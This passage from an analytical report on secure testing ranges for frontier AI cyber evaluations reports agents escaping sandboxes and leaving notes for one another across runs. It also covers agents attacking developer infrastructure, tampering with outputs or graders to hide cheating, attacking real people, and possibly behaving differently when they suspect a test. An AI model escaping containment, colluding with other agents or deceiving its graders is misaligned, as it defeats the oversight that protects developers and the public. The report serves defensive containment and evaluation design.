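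OpenAI's shared package server was nearly a flaw of this kind, and many workloads used the same login for it. A false belief can have a similar effect. Anthropic mistakenly believed that Irregular's environment was offline, which affected how it wrote its prompts and probably how closely it watched the runs.

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust." It also warned against checking a design only once, because several harmless-looking changes made weeks apart can together open a gap.

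### When agents share discoveries

The 63% figure assumes that nothing learned in one run helps the next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents meant to work independently shared their findings and continued from where others had stopped. This let them pool effort and computing power across separate evaluations.

Agents can be much more likely to escape if they share notes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that escaping requires three separate discoveries, and that any one agent has a 1% chance of making each of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. For 100 agents working separately, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1 in 10,000. If the same 100 agents can leave notes for one another, only one of them has to make each discovery. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, for each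 discovery, so the chance that they collect all three is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25%. Sharing notes makes an escape about 2,500 times more likely in this example, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

The example leaves out that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Stored notes help with these too, because a later agent can start from an earlier agent's result. When agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, they regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in readable storage.

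Runs can also fail together without any messages between them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Agents running on the same model and stuck on the same kind of task may well look for the same way out at about the same time. It would therefore be a mistake to treat thousands of runs as independent trials, even if each had a perfectly private sandbox.

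Clearing the shared storage may not be enough to make the runs independent again. OpenAI incidentally wiped the message board when it rebuilt the package server in early July, but by 8 July agents had created a new one in a different form. Some of these agents ran on a model trained while the first board existed. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training models to work in teams. If so, clearing the storage would not remove the behaviour, because the model had learned it in training.

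A range can still remove the easiest channels. It can give each run its own read-only copy of the software library, so no agent can leave a note there, and erase the storage and replace the credentials when the run ends. These measures take more disk space and preparation time. They also prevent tests of deliberate teamwork, unless the tester sets up a separate group of agents that can talk only to one another.

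### What testers changed after the summer

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, in its research clusters, the company first paused any frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then decided workload by workload what could resume. It required every workload in the affected environment to run inside a small virtual machine, initially blocked all outbound traffic, and removed the package server.

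The permanent design in OpenAI's August technical report has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to keep a compromised machine from rewriting the rules that confine it. High-risk workloads have no direct or indirect route to the live internet and can use only a service that holds stored web content. Staff could still approve access to live pages for other research, case by case.

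In October OpenAI went further by replacing live internet access with a stored version of the web when training its advanced models, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to the year's incidents. OpenAI described offline environments for evaluation as well as training. An agent working with stored pages can still search and read, but it can't post a message, log in to an account or attack the site that a page came from.

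OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment, with large computing budgets. The findings OpenAI listed include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These are much the same kinds of failure as in the summer, even though engineers had strengthened the environment in response to those failures. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for them and publishing the result before outsiders could find them. But a clean result would show only that the current models found nothing within their budgets. The next model might find something, so the exercise has to be repeated with each one.

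The changes delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, were waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI also estimated that the added monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. An evaluator without a large security team would probably take longer to make the same changes.

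AISI's problem was different because its agents had used a connection that staff gave them on purpose. Before restarting its highest-risk tests, AISI committed to live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. It announced on 1 October that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It called this only the first phase of the work, and some tests were presumably still on hold. The new restrictions probably bring the controls on its cyber ranges closer to those on its other tests, but they also make the agents less like the attackers AISI wanted to imitate.

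The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, and it covers agents that can run code or use credentials and networks, as well as models with reduced safeguards. It tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or network connection. It also tells them to keep permissions narrow and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. That advice fits OpenAI's case closely, because the agents' shared login for the package server let them build the first message board.

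The guidance defines the testing harness to include the supporting infrastructure, so a package server is part of what the tester has to secure, even if another department runs it. An organisation that had mapped its harness this way in the spring would at least have had to consider what OpenAI's agents could do with their package server. However, the guidance is advisory, and its four key actions do not include an air gap.

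### Whether an air gap is now required

About a week after OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that a sandbox no longer suffices and that "air-gapping now kind of isn't optional anymore." Sidhu argued that agents will look for a weakness in whatever layer they are in, then move to the next. In the same article, Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl was more cautious, saying that testers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation such as an air gap. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology said that the industry needs a safe place to test these models and that the company's own test centre provides one.

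All three work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in the answer. Their argument is still worth considering, and it has grown stronger since July. OpenAI rebuilt its environment with the incident in mind, and its models still found ways out of virtual machines and onto the internet. If engineers with that much money and motivation can't be sure of closing every route in software, removing the network cable looks sensible.

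Most of the summer's incidents are weaker evidence for an air gap than they first appear, because an ordinary default-deny network, if checked, would also have stopped the agents at AISI and Irregular. Only OpenAI's agents clearly defeated network restrictions. Disconnecting the package server would have closed the route they used, though perhaps not every route they could have found.

Another reply is that an air gap is never complete, because the software behind it still needs updates. Each update that staff bring in could carry something harmful, but skipping updates leaves old flaws that an agent can exploit. Removable drives have carried malware across air gaps before. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and which security researchers identified in 2010, could spread on USB drives and probably entered its target that way.

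Test results also have to leave the range, and the agent has written much of their content. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to tamper with their outputs, or with the program that graded them, to hide that they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. But a person will read the transcript from an air-gapped range, an AI system will probably summarise it, and the agent might write something meant to influence either. Operators can reduce the risk by exporting only plain text, using each drive once and reading the files on a computer that is also offline.

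An air gap is still useful, although these objections show that it is not sufficient. An agent with a network connection can try to get through it at any moment of the run, thousands of times. With an air gap, a drive crosses only when a person carries it, perhaps a few times a day, and someone can inspect it first. One of those crossings could still go wrong, but reducing thousands of automatic attempts to a few supervised ones is a large gain.

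The strongest objection to an air gap is that some tests need live services. Some autonomy evaluations measure whether an agent could open an account with a cloud provider, pay for computing power and keep itself running there, which stored web pages and a local library of tools can't show. Many cloud services also run only on their owner's computers, so a range can imitate them but can't install them. An air-gapped range therefore has to use a replica for these tests or give up the measurement.

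OpenAI has not publicly adopted an air gap as its general rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, still describes containment during research in terms of sandboxed environments. Sandboxing is defensible for most of a developer's work, since most of that work has nothing to do with hacking. It is harder to defend when a model with exceptional hacking skills and no safeguards takes a test such as ExploitGym, which needs no live network access once the software is installed. An air gap would then add preparation time but reduce accuracy little, so Sidhu's conclusion seems right.

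If a test needs a live service and a replica won't work, the remaining option is a connection on which a person approves each outgoing request. This is slow, since a reviewer who spent a minute on each request would need nearly 17 hours for an agent that made 1,000. The reviewer would also have to recognise a harmful request that looked routine.

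## Hosting the model, and what a secure site would cost

An air gap has to enclose the model as well as the agent's tools, so the operator of a shared range has to decide where the weights will be. They can stay with the developer or move to the range for the test, or the developer can build the range around them in its own data centre.

### Where the model runs

If the model's weights stay with the developer, as in most outside tests, every step of a run crosses a network link. This rules out a full air gap, but the link needn't run over the internet. A private line that carries only text to one developer's servers would give an escaped agent far fewer places to go. It would still lead to the developer, so a failure at the range could become a break-in at the developer's data centre.

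The developer can also read whatever crosses the link, including the tasks. After a few campaigns it would know many of the range's tests and might accidentally train its next model on them. Tests that involve classified material, such as nuclear weapons design, probably couldn't run this way.

If the weights move to the range, staff can run the model inside the air gap, where the developer can't see the tasks and the developer's usage caps don't apply. But the developer must trust another organisation with its most valuable file, perhaps in the version without refusals. The move also puts the agent in the same building as its own weights. An agent that took over the range's machines might copy or alter the model, although it couldn't send the copy out of a sealed site.

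A range inside the developer's data centre avoids the extra copy. The developer seals off a room with its own machines, and outside testers bring their tasks there. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site evaluation as one way to reduce the risk of giving outsiders deep access to a model. But the developer owns the machines and keeps the logs, and the testers have to trust that the model in the room is the one it plans to release. The room would also need strong separation from the rest of the building, since OpenAI's agents got from a test environment into research infrastructure in July. With five developers, each would need its own room, and the testers would have to carry the same unpublished software flaws into all of them.

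### What Security Level 5 demands

The choice depends largely on how well each site can protect the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. It also lists the minimum measures RAND thought each level would require, including multiple independent layers of defence from level 3 upwards.

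| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

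At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except when the developer is using them to serve customers. Everyone who enters works under supervision, guards routinely inspect devices, and the hardware disables most communication. The software and hardware come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so if a machine fails, an engineer isn't allowed to connect an outside laptop to find the fault. A range with a four-week booking could lose days of testing as a result.

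In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore an informed but untested guess about what would be enough.

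Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a draft set of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Some of what they ask for isn't on sale yet, including AI processors that can shut out the computer they are plugged into and resist physical tampering. Chip makers need years to add such features.

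The design by Thiergart and colleagues would suit a testing range. The weights stay in an enclave, a small isolated zone in a single building that runs only approved code. AI agents run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the same air-gapped network. Dedicated encrypted links can extend that network to other sites, so a developer and a range could in principle share one closed network, with the weights at the developer's end and the targets at the range's. But Thiergart and colleagues say it is still an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state. The draft also leaves out measures aimed at misaligned models, so a range would have to add its own.

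A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is meant to stop theft even if everything else fails, but it protects less as the test grows. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and an agent produces 400 bytes of text a second. If every byte secretly carried a piece of the weights, one agent would need about 79 years to send them all. A test with 10,000 agents would have to allow 10,000 times as much legitimate traffic, enough to send the weights in about three days. A limit that works well for a small test would therefore do little in one as large as OpenAI's ExploitGym run. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

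A range may not have to reach SL5 to be worth using. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights, and a thief can target whichever copy is less protected. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of losing the weights to a foreign state in a given year. Keeping a second copy at an equally weak range would raise the chance to 19%, while keeping it at a range with a 1% chance would raise it only to 10.9%. Spending heavily to get the range from 1% to 0.1% would hardly change the total unless the developer improved its own security too. Developers may have room to improve, since according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, they sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

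That reasoning applies to a single developer's model. A range that held several companies' weights at once would need better protection than any one of those companies would. It could limit the extra protection needed by holding one model at a time and erasing it after the test.

### What testers can find with each kind of access

Whether the weights have to move depends on what the testers want to do with them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

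With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. They may also get the helpful-only version, see the model's written reasoning and switch off its filters. This is enough to find many dangerous capabilities, and the written reasoning can show whether a model failed a task or declined to do it. But testers can't try every query someone might send, and the method doesn't reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

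Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it on the tester's own data. One of the most useful additions is the probability the model gave to each piece of text. If a model would solve a task once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it succeed. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the model was to write a known solution. Fine-tuning also makes the upper estimate of the model's abilities more reliable.

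White-box access lets testers see and change all of the model's internal states and train it towards any objective. Changing those states can reveal dangerous capabilities that queries miss. Testers can also look for internal signs of lying, which might help expose a model that is deliberately underperforming.

A developer can offer much of this over a network without handing over the weights, but testers can then use only the tools the developer has built into the connection. A tester who holds the weights can run any experiment without asking, including one the developer would rather not see. Deep remote access also leaks information. Testers can work out details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and with white-box access they might be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

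Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for step changes or when a release depends on the result. By that standard, nearly all the models that justify a dedicated range would need white-box access.

Deep access is of little use without enough time to test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some of the testers who spoke to Axios in July 2026 had only days, on their shared and capped connection. They also said some benchmarks were becoming too expensive to run because larger tests use more computing power. Lawrence Chan attributed all of these limits to access being voluntary.

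A range with its own processors would remove the shared usage cap. It wouldn't give testers more days and might leave them with fewer, because staff would have to transport the weights, install them and check that the model runs as it did at the developer's site. If that took three working days, it would take more than half of a one-week window. A range that holds the weights therefore makes sense only if developers also agree to longer tests.

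### What it would cost

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged CAISI, called CAISI+, with an air-gapped SL5 site at its core and extra computing power from the Department of Energy's national laboratories for less sensitive tests. Equipping the site would cost little by the industry's standards. The memo cites other researchers' estimate that 128 to 512 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier models. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train one version of Llama.

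For the whole of CAISI+, the Federation estimated $155 million to $275 million for set-up and $67 million to $155 million a year after that. Over five years, in millions of dollars:

Low: 155 + 5 × 67 = 490

High: 275 + 5 × 155 = 1,050

Most of the money would go on the site and its staff regardless of how many tests are run, so the cost per test depends heavily on the number of tests. At ten test campaigns a year, or 50 in total, each would cost $9.8 million to $21 million. At 15 a year, about the rate at which AISI has tested models, each would cost $6.5 million to $14 million. If only two models a year were dangerous enough to need the site, each campaign would cost $49 million to $105 million.

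These figures overstate the cost of a range because CAISI+ would do much more than run one. It would also warn the President about AI emergencies and fund research on making models reliable. If half of the money went to the range and it ran ten campaigns a year, each campaign would cost roughly $5 million to $10.5 million.

But the estimate could also be too low. The Federation expected construction to begin 12 to 18 months after the start. If the site opened at the end of the second year, it would operate for only three of the first five years and run 30 campaigns instead of 50. The memo also predates the draft SL5 standard, which calls for shielded racks, specialised processors and elaborate staff vetting. The Federation hoped for full capacity by early 2027, at least a year before the task force thinks SL5 will be possible.

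The cost of a secure site depends heavily on what it is for. In another proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, put the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The plan starts with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. A testing range could be much like one of these pilots, and building it first would show whether the SL5 measures work before anyone spends billions on them.

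### Whether 512 GPUs are still enough

The GPU estimate probably still holds for running a single model. Nscale (2026), a cloud provider, equates 512 current NVIDIA GPUs with seven server racks. Each rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so a model of several terabytes would fit in one, with memory left to run many agents. Developers don't disclose the sizes of their newest models, but those models would have to be several times larger than the "terabytes" that RAND assumed in 2024 to exceed the memory of even 128 GPUs.

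Tests have grown faster than that. AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges in July took 122 runs, which a small cluster could handle, but OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Suppose each GPU can serve ten agents at once, though this number varies a great deal with the model and the speed required. Then 512 GPUs could run about 5,100 agents, or 4,300 if monitoring needs an extra 20%, as OpenAI estimated. With monitoring, a test with 20,000 agents would need five batches. Training a model on dangerous tasks to find its limit would take even more processors.

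A range could accept slower tests or buy more racks, which are easier to add than building space or staff. Even at $5 million each, seven racks would cost $35 million, less than a quarter of the lowest set-up estimate.

### What governments are paying now

CAISI's budget is far below any of these figures. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts its fiscal 2026 funding at up to $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts current spending at $11 million and the fiscal 2027 request at $28 million, which would still be less than half of the Federation's lowest annual figure. It also shows no money for construction or major renovation at NIST in 2027.

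Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the work the government has already assigned to CAISI would cost up to $84 million, including computing, contractors and staff. A secure range would presumably add to that cost.

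NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a rough idea of what testing costs without such a site. CAISI would have $27 million in total, slightly less than in the June presentation, and would aim to publish eight rapid evaluation reports in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. That is about $3.4 million per report in 2027, though the money also pays for other work. The secure site would therefore make each test several times more expensive.

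### One site or several

Staffing is as strong a reason as money to build only one site. NIST's request would pay for 34 new posts at CAISI, but only two are for senior specialists in cyber offence, with listed salaries of about $144,000 and $169,000. Splitting them between two sites would leave one at each. For security, Thiergart and colleagues want at least two people with top-level vetting present wherever someone works unescorted near protected systems. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 336 person-hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before allowing for leave, and a second site would need nine more.

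With a single site, developers would also have to queue. If each campaign took four weeks, in line with the European code, and the site could run one at a time, ten campaigns would fill only 40 weeks of the year. But if requests arrived at random, the average developer would still wait almost seven weeks for its turn. Few companies would delay a release that long for a voluntary test. If the site could run two campaigns at once, the average wait would fall to a few days.

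The second slot could be in the same building as the first, in a separate bay with its own machines, storage and networks. The same guards could protect both bays, and staff could erase and rebuild one while a test runs in the other. So the queue is a reason to build more than one bay, but it has little bearing on how many sites there should be.

Theft is a stronger objection to a single site. A spy who got into a shared range could steal each company's model as it arrived, even if staff erased every model after its test. The companies would also worry about one another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the techniques behind a model. Separate bays and schedules would reduce that risk, but the range's own staff would still see every company's work. More sites would limit what one intruder or careless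 employee could reveal, but each would have to be as secure as the first, and the specialists who could secure them are scarce.

With a single site, one failure can also disrupt testing for every developer. AISI's pause after its July incident delayed its most dangerous tests for about two months. If every developer depended on one range, a similar pause would mean they all had to delay their releases or test on their own, less isolated machines.

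Starting with one site that has at least two separate bays looks better, since nobody has yet built a site to SL5. When it closed, developers would still need somewhere to test, and a sealed room in a developer's own data centre could serve for a few weeks. If a second shared site followed, it should have a different design. An exact copy would let testing continue after a fire or flood at the first site, but both would have to close if an agent found a way out of the first.

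## Targets realistic enough to give a true result

As well as a secure building and enough processors, a range needs something for the agents to attack. An easy target makes a mediocre model look dangerous, and an incomplete one can make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when told only the goal. A test on a poorly defended network can't show that a model can do either.

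### What has to be built

The usual target is an imitation company. Virtual machines act as its office computers, file servers and login servers, and a directory records who may use what. Each invented employee needs an account with plausible permissions, including a few that a real company would have forgotten to remove. The network also needs ordinary traffic, with employees logging in, opening files and sending email all day. Without it, the agent would have no credentials to intercept and no activity to hide among, so any defender would spot it immediately.

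The defenders can be software that blocks suspicious programs, a team that watches for alarms, or an AI system that investigates them and shuts the intruder out. Without defenders, an agent can guess passwords and scan machines without having to avoid detection. Irregular scores evasion separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows why that is useful. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the company's network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Tests without defenders would have shown the improvement in attack skills, but not that the new model was hardly any better at staying hidden.

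Designers also have to decide how the target will be vulnerable. If they plant the flaws, they know that a solution exists and can count the steps towards it. But the agent can then gain an advantage it wouldn't have against a real company, by guessing how test designers think. They can instead install current software, configure it as a careful company would, and see what the agent finds. A failure is then hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, uses both approaches in its index of AI hacking ability. Its easy test has planted flaws in a small part of a program, and its difficult one requires the agent to find a new flaw in a large part.

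Published flaws become less useful for testing as they age. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's benchmark results, reports that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of that gap may be due to memory, since a model can read about older flaws during training.

A copy of a real system avoids some of these problems. When AISI had models search a replica of its own research platform, one of them found a five-step route that nobody had planted. AISI's engineers thought the route was comprehensible but unintuitive, and unlikely to come up in a routine review. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in model time. Replicas contain accidental untidiness that designers find hard to invent, but a company that lends one to a shared range also reveals where its own systems are weak.

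Scoring needs more than a flag at the end of a long attack, because most models would never reach it and would all score zero. Booz Allen bases its scores on network traffic and machine logs, and ignores what the model claims to have done. Logs also help catch the cheating that AISI found in all its cyber evaluations, since they show whether an agent took the route it reported. On a target with natural flaws, though, nobody can list the steps beforehand, so the scorer has to rely on a few milestones, such as control of the first machine.

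### AISI's ranges in 2026

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of the institute's staff, traces AISI's approach to 2023, when evaluators mostly graded models' answers to questions. AISI instead focused on automated tests and commissioned its own capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a range makes the agent chain many steps across several machines.

In March 2026, AISI reported results for seven models on two such ranges. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network. An attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

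Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. The model failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

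AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that, a month later, a newer version of the same model finished both ranges, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Testers who run each model only once, shortly before release, could miss a change of that size between versions.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the target as a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps separate login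 systems for its corporate, management and research networks. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software. The agent starts on a computer with network access but no company account. It is told to take administrative control of the research network but gets no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range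 to hold for a lot longer."

The median run used fewer tokens than AISI had allowed on the much easier range in April, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the result. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, although 12 successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would manage 12 in a row about one time in 20. The newer models' success also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because those failures alone could have meant that the network had no way in.

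Several features made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automatic protection but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to intrusions. Its software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. But it also lacked things that might have helped an attacker, including real users to deceive and the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. It had no cloud login services, which most organisations now rely on. These differences don't all affect the success rate in the same direction, so the 100% figure can't be taken as the rate for real companies.

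The most awkward limit was an error in the range's router settings, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore don't show that the agents could have got through the outer layer unaided, which matters for a threshold that mentions attacks from start to finish. They do show that agents with this access could take control of the research network by routes nobody had planned. According to Zorz, the agents formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

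Irregular, by contrast, found that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both results may be right, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the router error helped AISI's agents.

Replacing a target costs far more than using it. Twelve runs at the median price come to about $2,000, while a replacement takes five months of specialists' work. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range from 10 to 13 November, and success rate alone can no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one there. Targets also have to be easy to clone, so that attempts can run in parallel. GPT-6 Astra's 11 attempts would have taken about 20 days if run one after another, which is most of a four-week booking.

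### How the budget changes the answer

AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. From the results it calculates each model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In February it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the tasks could barely measure them.

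With the cap in place, the tests had understated the models' ability. Six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but a range built to find a model's limit would have to remove it and set longer tasks.

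### Targets for autonomy evaluations

To find out whether an agent could sustain itself, testers have to imitate the services it would rely on. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes some of what such an agent would do. It would avoid discovery, for instance by routing its activity through a network of relay machines, and defend itself against hijacking. It would also start extra copies of itself and improve its own scaffolding. In 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication.

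A simulated cloud provider is the easiest service to build. It needs a sign-up page, a price list and controls that start real virtual machines on the range's own hardware. The agent also needs something to copy other than its own weights, because copying those would create the danger the test is meant to measure. A dummy file of the same size would show whether the agent can move that much data, and a small harmless model would show whether it can start a working copy.

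Payments are harder to imitate. A range can run a pretend bank and let the agent sell its work to scripted customers, but the designers decide what those customers will pay, so the agent's income partly reflects the designers' assumptions. A simulated bank also can't reproduce fraud checks that real banks keep secret and change often. Identity checks have the same problem, because companies that verify documents and faces have good reason to keep their methods secret.

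Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of opening a cloud account, a 50% chance of earning enough to pay for it, and an unknown chance of passing the identity check. If the designers set that chance at 10%, the agent sustains itself in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%, of runs. If they set it at 50%, the figure is 20%, so their guess can change the result fivefold. They would do better to report each step separately and to ask a verification company to install a copy of its real system on the range.

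### What isolation takes away

An isolated agent can't download tools, look up documentation or write to the victim's employees unless the range supplies a substitute. These limits may matter less as models improve, because agents that write and repair their own tools, as they did in Zero Energy, need to download fewer.

The simplest substitute, a local archive of software, manuals and published flaws, goes out of date and omits whatever staff didn't think to include. But if the archive logs every request it can't meet, staff can see what was missing, add it and repeat the failed runs. An agent that still fails probably lacks the skill.

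Simulated websites can test more because the agent can post to them. A copy of a code-sharing site would show whether an agent tries to slip harmful code into someone's project, without involving a real project. The copy can hold only a small fraction of the real site, so an agent that follows enough links will reach a page that is missing. Another AI model can solve this by generating each page when the agent requests it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its July incident, used a simulator of this kind, which wrote the results of every command. This made it practical to run 100 varied scenarios and kept the agents off the internet. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%.

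Scripted people are the weakest of the substitutes. A script can answer only the messages its author expected. A language model playing an employee can answer anything, but nobody knows whether it is as gullible as a real employee, and the measured success of a deception depends on that. Testers could compare the model's replies with those of volunteers who had agreed to receive deceptive messages. Until they do, they can use a range to record that an agent attempted a deception, but not to estimate how often a real person would have believed it.

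Isolation can also weaken the target's defences. On Zero Energy, AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature worked badly inside nested virtual machines. Containment usually relies on virtual machines, so other ranges will probably have the same problem. A dedicated site could run those Windows computers directly on physical hardware and leave the feature on.

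### Agents that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between an agent's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated and its suspicion that someone is testing its behaviour. Either could make a test result misleading. An agent that suspects a simulation could be more reckless than it would be in reality, since it thinks nobody can get hurt, while one that suspects a test could be more careful.

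Most of the eight models in the 100 scenarios questioned in more than half of their runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra more often stated that the services were real. Their judgement was unreliable. The simulator invented the GitHub site in two runs with Mythos 5, which took a security certificate as proof that the site was real in one run and correctly decided in the other that the certificate and everything else on the site were fake.

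Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders less, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it recognised the test's purpose in 45% of cases. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

When an evaluation measures only capability, it matters less if the agent knows it is being tested. An agent that breaks into the network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. The exception is an agent that recognises the test and deliberately fails. Operators can therefore be open about the test when measuring what a model can do, and keep the more convincing disguises for tests of what it chooses to do.

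### Why Mythos 5 took real people for part of the test

During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this mistake was reasonable.

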